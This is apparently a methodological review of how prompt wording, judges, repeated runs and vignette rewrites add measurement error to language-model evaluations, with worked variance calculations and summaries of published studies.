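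These coefficients also depend on the items. If the requests in Kishore's example had half the variance in quality, the coefficient for four wordings and one model would fall from 0.84 to 0.72, with errors of the same size. In a simulation, Zhu held a judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the responses varied, and a related reliability coefficient went from 0.01 to 0.68. A coefficient from one set of items may not apply to another, so researchers should report the variance components themselves.

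### Bias that every wording shares

The true value $t_i$ is an average over wordings, and it can differ from $\theta_i$, the quantity the evaluator wants to measure. If every wording adds the same bias $\beta$, then $t_i = \theta_i + \beta$, and averaging does not reduce the bias. For example, if the bias is 5 points and the wording effect has a standard deviation of 4, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{25 + 16} \approx 6.4$ points with one wording and $\sqrt{25 + 16/20} \approx 5.1$ with 20 independent ones.

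Kishore built such a bias into the simulated ratings by making the models, but not the human raters, reward longer requests. The average over four wordings and three models still had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human rating and met every conventional standard for agreement. The bias even made the ratings look more reliable, because requests differ in length and the analysis treats any stable difference between requests as real. The estimated variance between requests was 1.089 for the models and 0.871 for people.

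Kishore detected the problem by subtracting the human ratings from the models' ratings and comparing the difference with length. For each standard deviation of extra length, about 9.5 words, the models' ratings rose by 0.23 points relative to the human ones. This test needs human ratings and a suspicion about what might be raising the models' ratings, so a bias that nobody thinks to test for could remain.

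A flaw in the test materials can also persist across wordings. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, describe an early version of their benchmark, later withdrawn, that always listed the correct candidate first when a judge had to choose between two. A judge that always answered "A" would have looked perfect. Rewording the question would not have exposed the flaw, since the correct candidate would still have come first. Their stability score measures only whether a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdict under both wordings for every item gets a perfect score.

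In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) found shared bias in real data. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons under several prompts, and compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Combining their ratings did not improve the match with pupils' learning and often made it worse, even when the researchers used only cases where all the combined models agreed.

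This study is not a clean test of averaging over paraphrases, because pupils' progress over a year is a noisy measure of one lesson's quality and the ensembles combined models as well as prompts. The choice of prompt alone accounted for about 2% of the variation in error, but that estimate was very imprecise (interval 0% to 58%). The study is still a good reason to distrust agreement as evidence of accuracy.

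### Wordings as a sample

Psychologists faced a version of this problem decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark made well known in 1973. Two experimenters compare how people perform on nouns and on verbs. Each picks some words at random, tests many people on them and finds a statistically significant difference, but in opposite directions. Each has good evidence about their own words but not about nouns and verbs in general, because testing more people does not make up for having few words.

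Clark called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A factor is fixed if the researcher cares only about the levels tested, and random if those levels are a sample from a larger set. A company that will use one prompt in its product can treat that prompt as fixed and ignore other wordings. A researcher who wants to claim how honest a model is in general has to treat the wordings as random and include the variation between them in the margin of error.

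The choice can change the result considerably. In Kishore's example, the coefficient for four wordings, three models and one run rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about those three models. The higher figure is legitimate, but it does not support any claim about other models.

Some studies of language models already follow this advice. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests whether models share human illusions about time, uses 6,684 pairs of scenarios built from 115 templates. Its analysis treats scenarios from the same template as related, so a quirk in one template is not counted as dozens of independent findings.

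Twenty paraphrases from Claude are at best a sample of what Claude writes in response to a given instruction to paraphrase, even if the statistical analysis treats the wordings as random. The analysis supports conclusions about such paraphrases, and extending those conclusions to other wordings requires a separate argument.

### Whose wordings the average describes

An equal-weight average over generated paraphrases weights each style by how often it appears in the generated set, not by how often users write that way. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when they are in polished sentences and 60% when they are in hurried fragments. If 18 of 20 generated prompts are polished and the other two are fragments, the average is 78%. If only 40% of users write polished sentences and the rest write fragments, the average for users is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%. Generating more prompts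 with the same mix of styles would not close this gap.

When an evaluator knows roughly how often each style occurs, the remedy is to generate prompts in each style and weight the results:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{users}} = \sum_k \pi_k \, \bar{s}_k$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of users who write in style $k$, and $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score for prompts in that style. Developers with usage logs can estimate these shares, but outside researchers often cannot. In that case, they should say which wordings they averaged over and not imply that the result describes typical use.

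Weighting styles also does not change what the prompts are about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from a public chatbot. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is partly by design, since most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. The benchmarks may also be closer to what attackers write. But paraphrasing every benchmark prompt 50 times would still test models on the same requests.

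An average can also hide opposite effects of different wordings. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek write five types of paraphrase: changed prepositions, synonyms, active or passive voice, formal style and African American English. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the open model Llama-3-8B's overall accuracy on the paraphrases differed by only 0.12% from its accuracy on the original prompts. But formal style raised its accuracy by 1.92%, and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. An evaluator who didn't know the type of each paraphrase would have seen neither effect.

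Larger effects appeared within single subjects. For Gemma3-12B, changing the grammatical voice lowered accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%. This result is much weaker than it looks. When the team checked their automatic filter, people approved only 43% of the voice changes it had accepted, so many of those questions may have been faulty. People approved 67% of the synonym changes and 93% of the formal-style changes, so the formal-style result deserves the most trust.

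### Means, medians and worst cases

The mean is the right summary when good and bad results can offset each other, for example when a developer wants to know how many of a million answers will be wrong. It needs sensible weights for the wordings, and a few wordings with extreme scores can shift it. If nine wordings score 80% and one scores 10%, the mean is 73% and the median is 80%.

The median is more useful if the 10% comes from a technical fault, such as a format that the scoring program cannot read. If the model really fails under that wording, the median hides a problem that one user in ten might encounter. Evaluators should therefore find out what caused an outlier before using the median to discount it. Neither the mean nor the median is informative when the scores form two groups. If half the wordings score 90% and half score 50%, both are 70%, a score that no wording produced. Evaluators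 should report the two groups separately in that case.

A low quantile suits a product that has to work for nearly everyone. If the 10th percentile is 65%, about nine in ten tested wordings score at least that well. With 20 wordings, this figure depends on the two or three lowest scores, so it is much less stable than the mean. The effective number of wordings calculated for a mean also does not apply to a low quantile. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of data, in which the same 1,000 related observations were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile.

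The worst-case score matters when one failure is serious or when someone can search for the wording that causes it, as with harmful requests. It is also the easiest summary to misread, because noise alone can lower it. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true score of 80%, and run-to-run noise gives each measured score a standard error of 4 points. The lowest measured score will average about 72.5%, even though wording has no effect. Testing more wordings would lower it further. An evaluator can correct for this by rerunning the worst few wordings and reporting only the new scores, along with the number of wordings searched.

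## How many wordings to run and what they cost

Running 100 wordings of a 1,000-item test takes 100,000 calls per model, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary run. Running every prompt five times raises this to 500,000, and having a judge grade each answer doubles it to a million.

The work of producing and checking the wordings depends on which text the evaluator rewords. Two experts who each spend two minutes on each of 100 versions of a short wrapper need less than seven hours in total. A hundred versions of each of 1,000 items are 100,000 texts, and one reader who spent a minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours. Evaluators who paraphrase items therefore have to rely on automatic checks and have people read only a sample. Testing reworded judge instructions takes less compute than testing reworded wrappers or items, because the evaluator can collect the tested models' replies once and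 have the judge grade them repeatedly.

Few evaluations need to run every item with every wording. A few thousand calls can be enough, and some of them may be better used on a second judge than on more wordings.

### Running a small part of the grid

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates a model's scores under many wordings from a small share of the possible calls. The full results would form a grid with a row for each wording and a column for each item, where a cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 100 wordings and 1,000 items, the grid has 100,000 cells, of which an evaluator might be able to afford 2,000.

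1. Choose the wording with the fewest calls so far, and pair it with the least-used item that it has not yet appeared with. Repeat this until the budget runs out. Each wording then has 20 answers, and each item has two.
2. Fit a logistic model to the 2,000 answers. It has one parameter $\theta_w$ for how much wording $w$ helps and one parameter $\beta_i$ for how hard item $i$ is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_w - \beta_i)}}$$

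3. Use the fitted model to predict the other 98,000 cells.
4. Average each row to get a score for each wording, sort the 100 scores and read off the quantiles.

Suppose the tested model answers 13 of the 20 items correctly under one wording. The raw score is 65%, with a standard error of about 11 points. If those items were harder than average, the logistic model might predict 707 correct answers on the other 980 items. The estimated score is then (13 + 707)/1,000, or 72%.

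Noise this large distorts quantiles as well as worst-case scores. If all 100 wordings had a true score of 70% and each was run on 20 items, the 5th percentile of their raw scores would be around 53%.

The basic version has to estimate 1,100 parameters from only 2,000 answers, so Maia Polo and colleagues also tried describing each wording by hand-picked features, such as line breaks and colons, or by an embedding shortened to 25 numbers. Answers to one wording can then improve the estimates for wordings with similar descriptions. The embedding version worked well on all three benchmarks they used, while the hand-picked features did poorly on one.

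On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the performance quantiles over 100 templates with as many model calls as two ordinary runs. PromptEval checked this against full results for 15 open models of the time, including versions of Llama-3 and Mistral. The templates differed in format, as Sclar and colleagues' did. The median was easy to estimate, but extreme quantiles needed more calls. With only 20 templates, the advantage over raw averages was smaller.

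The logistic model assumes that a wording that helps on one item helps on all items. Suppose a language model answers 90% of algebra items and 50% of history items correctly under wording A, and the reverse under wording B. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would score 70% under either wording. If 14 of the 20 items sampled for each wording are algebra, its expected score is 78% under A and 62% under B. When the two subjects are equally hard on average over all the wordings, the logistic model can only attribute this gap to a difference between A and B, and it carries the gap over into its estimates for the missing cells.

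Changing the template probably often alters results on individual questions without moving the average much. Hua and colleagues found steady averages on GPQA Diamond even though the template changed the result on almost half the questions. PromptEval's mathematical guarantee holds only if its logistic model is correct. An evaluator can test the logistic model by holding back a few hundred answers and comparing them with its predictions, separately for each type of item.

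An evaluator who needs only the average over wordings can skip the logistic model and average the 2,000 answers directly, because every wording and every item already counts equally.

### Estimating how many wordings are enough

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, offer a procedure for choosing the number of wordings. They generate random versions of a whole test, each with its own instruction, option order, option labels and separators. They then run one reference model on 100 versions and treat its average over all 100 as the true score.

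Next, they draw many groups of $n$ versions from the 100 and measure how far each group's average is from the true score. They aim for an error of at most one percentage point with 90% confidence, but in practice they are slightly stricter and take the smallest $n$ for which 95% of the groups come that close. They then run every other model on $n$ randomly chosen versions.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the numbers involved. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points across versions and the permitted error is $\varepsilon$ points, then

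$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

For an error of one point, this gives 16 versions if the standard deviation is 2 points, 35 if it is 3 and 97 if it is 5. With a standard deviation of 5, drawing groups from 100 versions would give only about 49. A group of 49 contains nearly half of the versions that define the "true" score, so its average is bound to be close to that score. If the procedure returns a large fraction of 100, the real requirement is higher.

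Lior and colleagues also want a reliable estimate of the variance between versions, but they use the same margin of 0.01 for it. The largest variance they report is about 0.005, so an estimate of zero would fall within that margin. For one of their benchmarks, SimpleQA, each version also used a new random sample of 1,000 questions, so the required number reflects differences between questions as well as wordings.

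The reference run is the expensive part, costing $420 for Llama-3.3-70B and $60 to $100 for each of the four other commercially hosted models. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, gave a safe upper limit for the number of versions the 70B model needed, so a cheap model may be enough for this run. An evaluator who cannot afford $n$ versions can accept a wider margin of error, which is about 1.9 points with ten versions and a standard deviation of 3 points.

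### Comparing wording with other sources of error

Precision about wording is worth little if most of the error comes from somewhere else. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing estimates several sources of error together, under the name "total evaluation error". The method extends the variance model for items, wordings and runs to include judges. For $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ runs at one temperature, a simplified version of the error variance is

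$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}\times\text{judge}}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVMR}$$

The item-by-judge term is large when judges disagree about particular replies, and the wording-by-judge term is large when a wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient. Researchers can estimate the components from a small crossed experiment and then use the formula to predict the error of other designs, as in Kishore's example.

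Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, replied to 36 of its prompts, giving 141 replies after three exclusions. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each labelled every reply safe or unsafe, using five wordings at three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. That makes 141 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 8 = 50,760 calls, which cost about $12.

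The five wordings were versions of the judges' instructions, so the experiment gives no evidence about how wording affects the tested models' behaviour.

Disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for 43.9% of the variance. Run-to-run noise and other unexplained variation made up about 28%, and differences between replies about 18%. Wording accounted for less than 5%. The disagreement came from the few borderline replies, such as refusals that some judges found inadequate.

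The usual design uses one wording, one judge and one run, which takes 141 calls. According to the formula, three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the usual design but reduce the error by only a further 3%. For no more money, a design with fewer items and more judges had a 9% lower standard error than the usual one.

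These percentages should not be applied to other tests. Judges labelled 94% of the replies safe, and the item-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87% when Messing used a logistic model instead of a linear one. The share also depended on the choice of judges. In a separate comparison, it was 24% for the original three and 61% for three leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rewordings, which may be more alike than human ones, so the figure for wording is best read as a minimum.

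Wording also mattered more in combination with judges than it did alone. Messing simulated developers who try several evaluation set-ups and report the best score. With variances from the safety test, differences between judges that depended on the wording made up 46% of the variance these developers could exploit, compared with 32% for differences in judges' overall strictness.

### Why a small share of variance can matter

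Messing found a different pattern on MMLU, where a program can check answers against a key. When three models answered 200 questions, differences between questions accounted for about 43% of the variance, differences in which questions each model could answer accounted for 21%, and run-to-run noise accounted for 20%. The general effect of wording accounted for only 0.5%.

Wording is the smallest of these components, but it contributes the most error to the test score if there is only one wording. The shares describe a single answer, while the score is an average over 200 questions. Averaging shrinks the 43% to 43/200, or about 0.2%, but leaves the 0.5% from wording unchanged.

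This explains why extra wordings helped in a comparison of three ways to allocate the same number of calls. Running one wording three times per question used two-thirds of the calls on repeats, with little benefit. Running one wording once per question was better until the 200 questions ran out, after which its error stopped falling. The third strategy, based on the variance components, ran new questions first and then new wordings. It halved the error of ordinary single-wording evaluation. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the right value at least 98% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the others.

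Messing also tested whether lower variance made labels more accurate. Nine people had judged which country each of 50 texts about political institutions favoured, and three model judges classified the same texts. A single combination of wording, judge and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, with a range of 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures, the approach chosen using the formula, raised agreement to 80%. Some single combinations did better, but a researcher without human labels could not have known which ones. The gain is suggestive at best because the test used only 50 texts.

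### Why more items cannot replace a second judge

A single judge applies the same preferences to every item it grades. If it scores long answers higher, and one of the tested models writes long answers, that model gains an advantage on item after item. This advantage does not average out across items, for the same reason that the effect of a single wording does not.

In the safety test, doubling the number of items, $N$, would lower the error variance by 38.7%. Doubling halves every term that contains $N$, so those terms must make up 77.4% of the total. The other 22.6% would remain even with unlimited items. With three judges, the standard error was 1.4 percentage points, and adding items alone could reduce it only to about 0.7. Using one judge instead of three would raise the variance by 106%.

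The formula treats the chosen judges as fixed. To draw conclusions about other judges, an evaluator should add $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}/M$ to account for differences in overall strictness. Using more items would not reduce this term either.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the limit for comparisons between models, using 350,000 judgments. Reliability here is the generalizability coefficient for ranking models. With one judge, as the number of items grows, it approaches

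$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{judge}}}$$

If real differences between models have a variance of 4 and the judge's preferences for particular models have a variance of 1, reliability cannot exceed 0.8, however many items are used.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, two judges with 30 items were as reliable (0.75) as one judge with 77 items. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items. This limit depends on which judges the evaluator considers, and it was higher for most other sets of questions when Anand included only current models as judges.

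Improving the judge's instructions can cost less than adding judges. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own template, a 10-point scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. This changes the instrument rather than paraphrasing it, so an evaluator should do it before generating any wordings. Asking judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one reduced the number needed to one. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the judge has to see both orders, which doubles the calls.

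### Running a pilot and dividing the budget

A pilot is a small trial run that shows where the error comes from. Messing recommends at least 30 items, with three wordings of each item and five runs of each wording, or 450 calls. If a judge grades the answers, a second judge should grade at least some of them. The evaluator uses the pilot to estimate the variance components, then puts them into the formula to compare the designs within budget. The final margin of error should come from the same formula, so that it includes the error from wording and judges.

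Three wordings are enough to notice a very large effect but not to measure it. If wording effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate with three wordings, and from about 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. When wording is the main concern, a pilot with 30 items, ten wordings and two runs of each combination is a better choice, and takes 600 calls.

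Suppose a pilot of an honesty test gives variances, in squared percentage points, of 900 for items, 16 for wording, 300 for item-by-wording effects and 900 for run-to-run noise. Wording accounts for less than 1% of the total variance. The table shows what 1,000 calls would achieve with a single judge, ignoring the judge's preferences.

| Design | Error variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
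| 1,000 items, one wording, one run | 18.1 | 4.3 |
| 200 items, one wording, five runs | 22.9 | 4.8 |
| 200 items, five wordings, one run | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 50 items, 20 wordings, one run | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 items, each with one of 20 wordings | 2.9 | 1.7 |

In the last design, the evaluator assigns the wordings at random, 50 items to each. Apart from the work of writing and checking 20 wrappers, this costs no more than an ordinary run, and it has by far the smallest error. However, it gives only a rough score for each wording and cannot separate item-by-wording effects from run-to-run noise, so the pilot needs a crossed design. The calculation assumes that the wordings are independent, so paraphrases from one model would reduce the error less.

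If the pilot had found a wording variance of 1 instead of 16, one wording with 1,000 items would have a standard error of 1.8 points, and 20 wordings would reduce it only to 1.5. More items or, in a judged test, another judge would then be a better use of the budget. Comparing two models may also need fewer wordings than testing one model against a fixed pass mark.

Repeated runs are usually the last thing to add, after new items and new wordings. For evaluators who have run out of both, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to choose the number of repeats. The evaluator runs 100 items ten times each to estimate the average run-to-run variance and the variance between items. They then choose enough repeats that the first variance, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the second. Because all ten runs of an item use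 the same prompt, this pilot cannot detect an effect of wording.

Some items also need more repeats than others. An item that the model answers correctly half the time gives much noisier results than one it answers correctly 99% of the time. The best allocation makes the number of runs proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, so the first item should get about five times as many runs as the second. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates these probabilities in a short pilot and then distributes the remaining runs. With average budgets of 8 to 64 runs per item, this lowered the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% compared with giving every item the same number. Knowing the probabilities in advance would have lowered it by about 60%, so much of the possible gain is lost because they have to be estimated.

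Repeats can also fail if responses are cached. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeated prompts, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. An evaluator should turn off caching, or check that every response has its own identifier, before concluding from a pilot that run-to-run noise is small.

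## Why a vignette cannot be freely rewritten

A benchmark can tolerate a few faulty paraphrases, because each one affects a single item among hundreds. A vignette study compares only a handful of cells, and its experimental manipulation depends on the details of the text. If a model freely rewrites each vignette, the finding can change even when every version reads well and seems to tell the same story.

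### What the fixed text does

In the example about Dana, who drains a tank into a river, a colleague gives the order in one cell and the plant manager gives it in another. Every other word is the same, so any difference in ratings must come from who gave the order. Suppose a model rewrites the two cells separately and produces "A colleague suggests that Dana drain the tank" and "The plant manager orders Dana to drain the tank". Both sentences are natural, since managers give orders and colleagues usually don't. But the force of the request now changes along with the rank of the person making it, and either could explain a lower rating in the manager's cell.

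Keeping a vignette's text fixed does not control what a reader infers from it. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that a model may infer unstated background from the factor being varied. A plant manager probably knows better than a colleague whether the tank is safe to drain, so Dana may seem less blameworthy for trusting the manager. The researcher can see this inference in the original vignette and test for it, but free rewriting could add a different one in every version.

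Cells also have to match in everything that is not a factor. A model rewriting the cell with two hundred victims might add that a town drew its drinking water from the river, to explain how so many people fell ill. That detail would also make Dana look more reckless than in the cell with two victims, so the measured effect of harm would include the effect of recklessness. Length has to match too, because a difference in prompt length between conditions may by itself change the answers, as Lin points out.

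Many researchers give models vignettes that people have already answered. Suppose people rated Dana's act 6 out of 10 on average, and a model that reads the same text rates it 8, so the model is harsher than people about this story. If the model had instead read that Dana "dumped waste" into the river, the two-point gap could come entirely from those words, and the researcher would need new human ratings for that version. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can stand in for the participants in published experiments, allows only rewrites that preserve the experimental logic, because any others would make the comparison with the original human results invalid.

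A control condition is a version in which the effect should be absent. For Dana, the tank could hold clean water, with nobody falling ill. If a model still rated her act as very wrong, the rating would probably reflect the mention of a chemical plant rather than any harm. Changing "clean water" to "treated water" would suggest that the water was once contaminated, even though both phrases sound innocent. A model could then reasonably rate her act as slightly wrong, and the researcher would mistake this for a bias against chemical plants.

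### Separate rewrites and shared wordings

Suppose a model rates how wrong Dana's act was from 0 to 100. Averaged over all acceptable wordings, the rating is 60 when a colleague gives the order and 50 when the manager does, so the manager's authority lowers it by 10 points. Each wording shifts both ratings together, with a standard deviation of 15 points, because some retellings sound harsher than others. It also shifts each rating separately, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The calculation ignores run-to-run noise, which would average out over many runs of each prompt.

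If both cells use the same harsh wording, which adds 15 points, the ratings are 75 and 65 and the difference is still 10. If the colleague's cell gets a mild rewrite and the manager's cell a harsh one, the ratings are 45 and 65, and the manager's authority seems to make the act worse by 20 points.

With $K$ separate rewrites for each cell, both kinds of shift remain in the contrast (the difference between the two cells), and its standard error is

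$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(15^2 + 4^2)}{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{482}{K}} \approx \frac{22}{\sqrt{K}}$$

If both cells share each wording, the 15-point shifts cancel and only the separate ones remain:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4^2}{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{32}{K}} \approx \frac{5.7}{\sqrt{K}}$$

The table compares the two designs. The second row assumes that the shifts follow a normal distribution.

| | Separate rewrites | Shared wordings |
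|---|---|---|
| Standard error with one wording per cell | 22 points | 5.7 points |
| Chance that one wording per cell reverses the 10-point effect | 32% | 4% |
| Wordings per cell for a standard error of 3 points | 54 | 4 |
| Texts to write and check | 108 | 8 |

Estimating an interaction takes more texts than estimating a single difference. To find out whether authority excuses Dana less when the harm is greater, the researcher compares two differences across four cells, which doubles the error variance. Reaching a standard error of 3 points then takes 108 separate rewrites per cell, or 432 texts. If the cells share the same wordings, it takes eight per cell, or 32 texts.

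These figures assume that the shifts are independent and average zero in every cell. A habit that appears in all of a generator's rewrites, such as a formal tone, would largely cancel in the contrast, but a habit that depends on the cell would not. For example, if the generator uses graver language whenever two hundred people fall ill, that language adds to the apparent effect of harm in every pair.

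### When the rewrite changes the factor

Rewriting can also change the strength of the factor (factor drift). A model might turn "two people" into "several people" and "two hundred people" into "many people". The sentences still differ in the intended direction, but the difference in harm is no longer hundredfold. A model might also turn "the plant manager" into "a supervisor", who has less authority.

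Let $\tau$ be the effect in the original vignette and $m$ the average strength of the factor in the rewrites, where 1 means unchanged. In the simplest case, the effect is proportional to the strength, and the average contrast approaches

$$m\,\tau$$

If the rewrites keep only 60% of the manager's authority, the 10-point effect shrinks to 6 points. This 4-point error is bias, so adding wordings does not reduce it. With four shared wordings, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{4^2 + 32/4} \approx 4.9$ points, and with 100 it is still about 4.0. Using the same wordings in both cells does not remove the bias either, because the cells can match in every other word while one has a supervisor where the manager should be.

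Drift can also introduce a different factor. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) separately varied whether the instructions encouraged selfish behaviour and what the model stood to gain. For its rewording test, the paper checked that no new version of the instructions mentioned rewards or penalties, which would have mixed the two factors. The main conclusions held under all three wordings, but the criteria, fixed in advance, allowed the largest effect of the instructions to be four times the smallest. The test therefore supports the conclusion about which factor matters most better than it supports any estimate of how much the instructions matter.

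Detailed instructions to the rewriting model reduce the danger. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used instructions that covered the objects, numbers, exposure time and order of the options, and that banned added hazards or moral rules. The study still excluded any rewrite that either of its two judges rejected.

### Small changes that are the factor

Asking a rewriting model to leave the events alone is not enough, because a factor can consist of a single clause. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used 302 dilemmas in which a person must choose whether to keep or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The lengths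 in the table are averages over all the dilemmas of each type.

| Version | Change to the hostage story | Average length | Shift in people's choices towards breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 36 words | – |
| Consequences | Adds that killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes | 46 words | 8.3 points |
| Emotion | Adds terrified screams on a recording | 49 words | 10.5 points |
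| Relationship | Makes the hostages "your family" | 38 words | 12.2 points |

Nearly all 22 models shifted their answers in the same direction as people did, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to the clause about consequences, while people responded most to the relationship.

An ordinary paraphrase of the base story could easily introduce one of these changes. "A gang is holding a group of terrified hostages" adds emotion, and "Killing the leader is the only way to prevent their deaths" makes a consequence explicit. Most readers would accept either as a faithful retelling, but the base version would then include part of what the experiment is supposed to add, so the measured effect would shrink.

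Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test how much an irrelevant rewording of the same length would change the answers. Some of the shift attributed to consequences or emotion could therefore come from adding any clause at all. This explanation is less likely for the relationship versions, which are barely longer than the base.

Changing who tells the story can also change a model's verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) compared several kinds of rewrite on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. Surface edits, such as changing a trivial detail, changed 7.5% of four models' verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed on repeated runs. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Yet two reviewers checked 100 rewrites of various kinds and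 judged that all of them preserved the core conflict.

Some of these changes in verdict may be justified, because a first-person narrator has an interest in looking good and a reader can fairly discount the account. The point-of-view rewrites also removed the forum's own vocabulary and came with different instructions for the judgment, so the 24.3% does not measure the effect of perspective alone. Even so, a third-person retelling is not a neutral paraphrase, since it changes something that affects the verdict. In another part of the experiment, short remarks about the narrator's past, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", also tended to increase the blame that models assigned to the narrator.

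In tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe, one word can change the correct answer. In a common false-belief task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The character cannot see inside, so they should believe that the bag contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn and no longer has a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests from 2023 in which Tomer Ullman made changes of this kind. GPT-3.5 often passed the original task but did not recognise that the change altered the character's belief.

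Lin reviews similar changes, such as having someone the character trusts reveal the contents, or asking about another character's belief. Lin discusses them under "prompt hypersensitivity", alongside changes in punctuation and option labels, but they are a different kind of change. Making the bag transparent changes the correct answer, so a model that still answers "chocolate" is not sensitive enough.

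De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new tasks based on Ullman's changes and found that models trained to reason step by step handled such variations more reliably. The 2023 failures are therefore weak evidence about current models. But a bad rewrite can still spoil the experiment, even with a better model. If "a transparent plastic bag" becomes "a plastic bag", the answer key may no longer be right, and a model that answers correctly can be marked wrong.

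Even the apparently neutral parts of a vignette can be part of the test. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that moral vignettes usually help the reader identify what is morally relevant, because their writers leave out irrelevant details, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and state the dilemma outright. With 12 published vignettes, human assessors judged four of six models better than ordinary respondents at identifying the morally relevant features. With 12 new scenarios, which used more neutral language and hid the relevant features among other details, none of the models did better than the respondents and three did worse.

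A rewriting model that adds everyday detail to make a story more natural could thus turn a test of moral judgment into a test of noticing which details matter. However, the comparison does not prove that wording caused the reversal, because the scenarios also differed and the models may have seen the published ones during training.

### An unbalanced set of moral dilemmas

A program can generate thousands of vignettes from fixed parts without a language model loosening the wording, but the cells can still end up unmatched. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a 2024 study by Takemoto that generated dilemmas this way about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The tested model chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which differed in who would die. Takemoto used the choices to estimate the model's preferences about the number of people saved,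 their age and sex, whether to save humans or pets, and several other factors.

Oh and Demberg reproduced the original results for Llama-2-7B with 50,000 dilemmas. They then relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" and left the dilemmas unchanged. Almost all the model's apparent preferences reversed, and nearly all its valid answers were "(B)". The combination was suspicious because, in a balanced set, a model that always gives the same letter should show no preference for old or young, since each group should benefit equally often from either option.

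The set of dilemmas was unbalanced. When the two cases differed in how many people would survive, Case 1 favoured the larger group about 75% of the time. It also favoured pets over humans and old people over young people about 75% of the time. A model that always chose Case 1 would have seemed to hold all three preferences. One case always favoured passengers and the other always favoured pedestrians, so an analyst could not separate a preference for one group from a preference for one position.

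The researchers regenerated the dilemmas with every level equally likely in either position. The open OLMo models then showed almost no preference on many of the factors. Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still showed some preferences, though many differed from those in the original study. Changing the labels to letters altered 20% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, and only 13% were the same under all 16 versions of the prompt. Some of these changes are probably run-to-run noise, because the temperature was 0.6.

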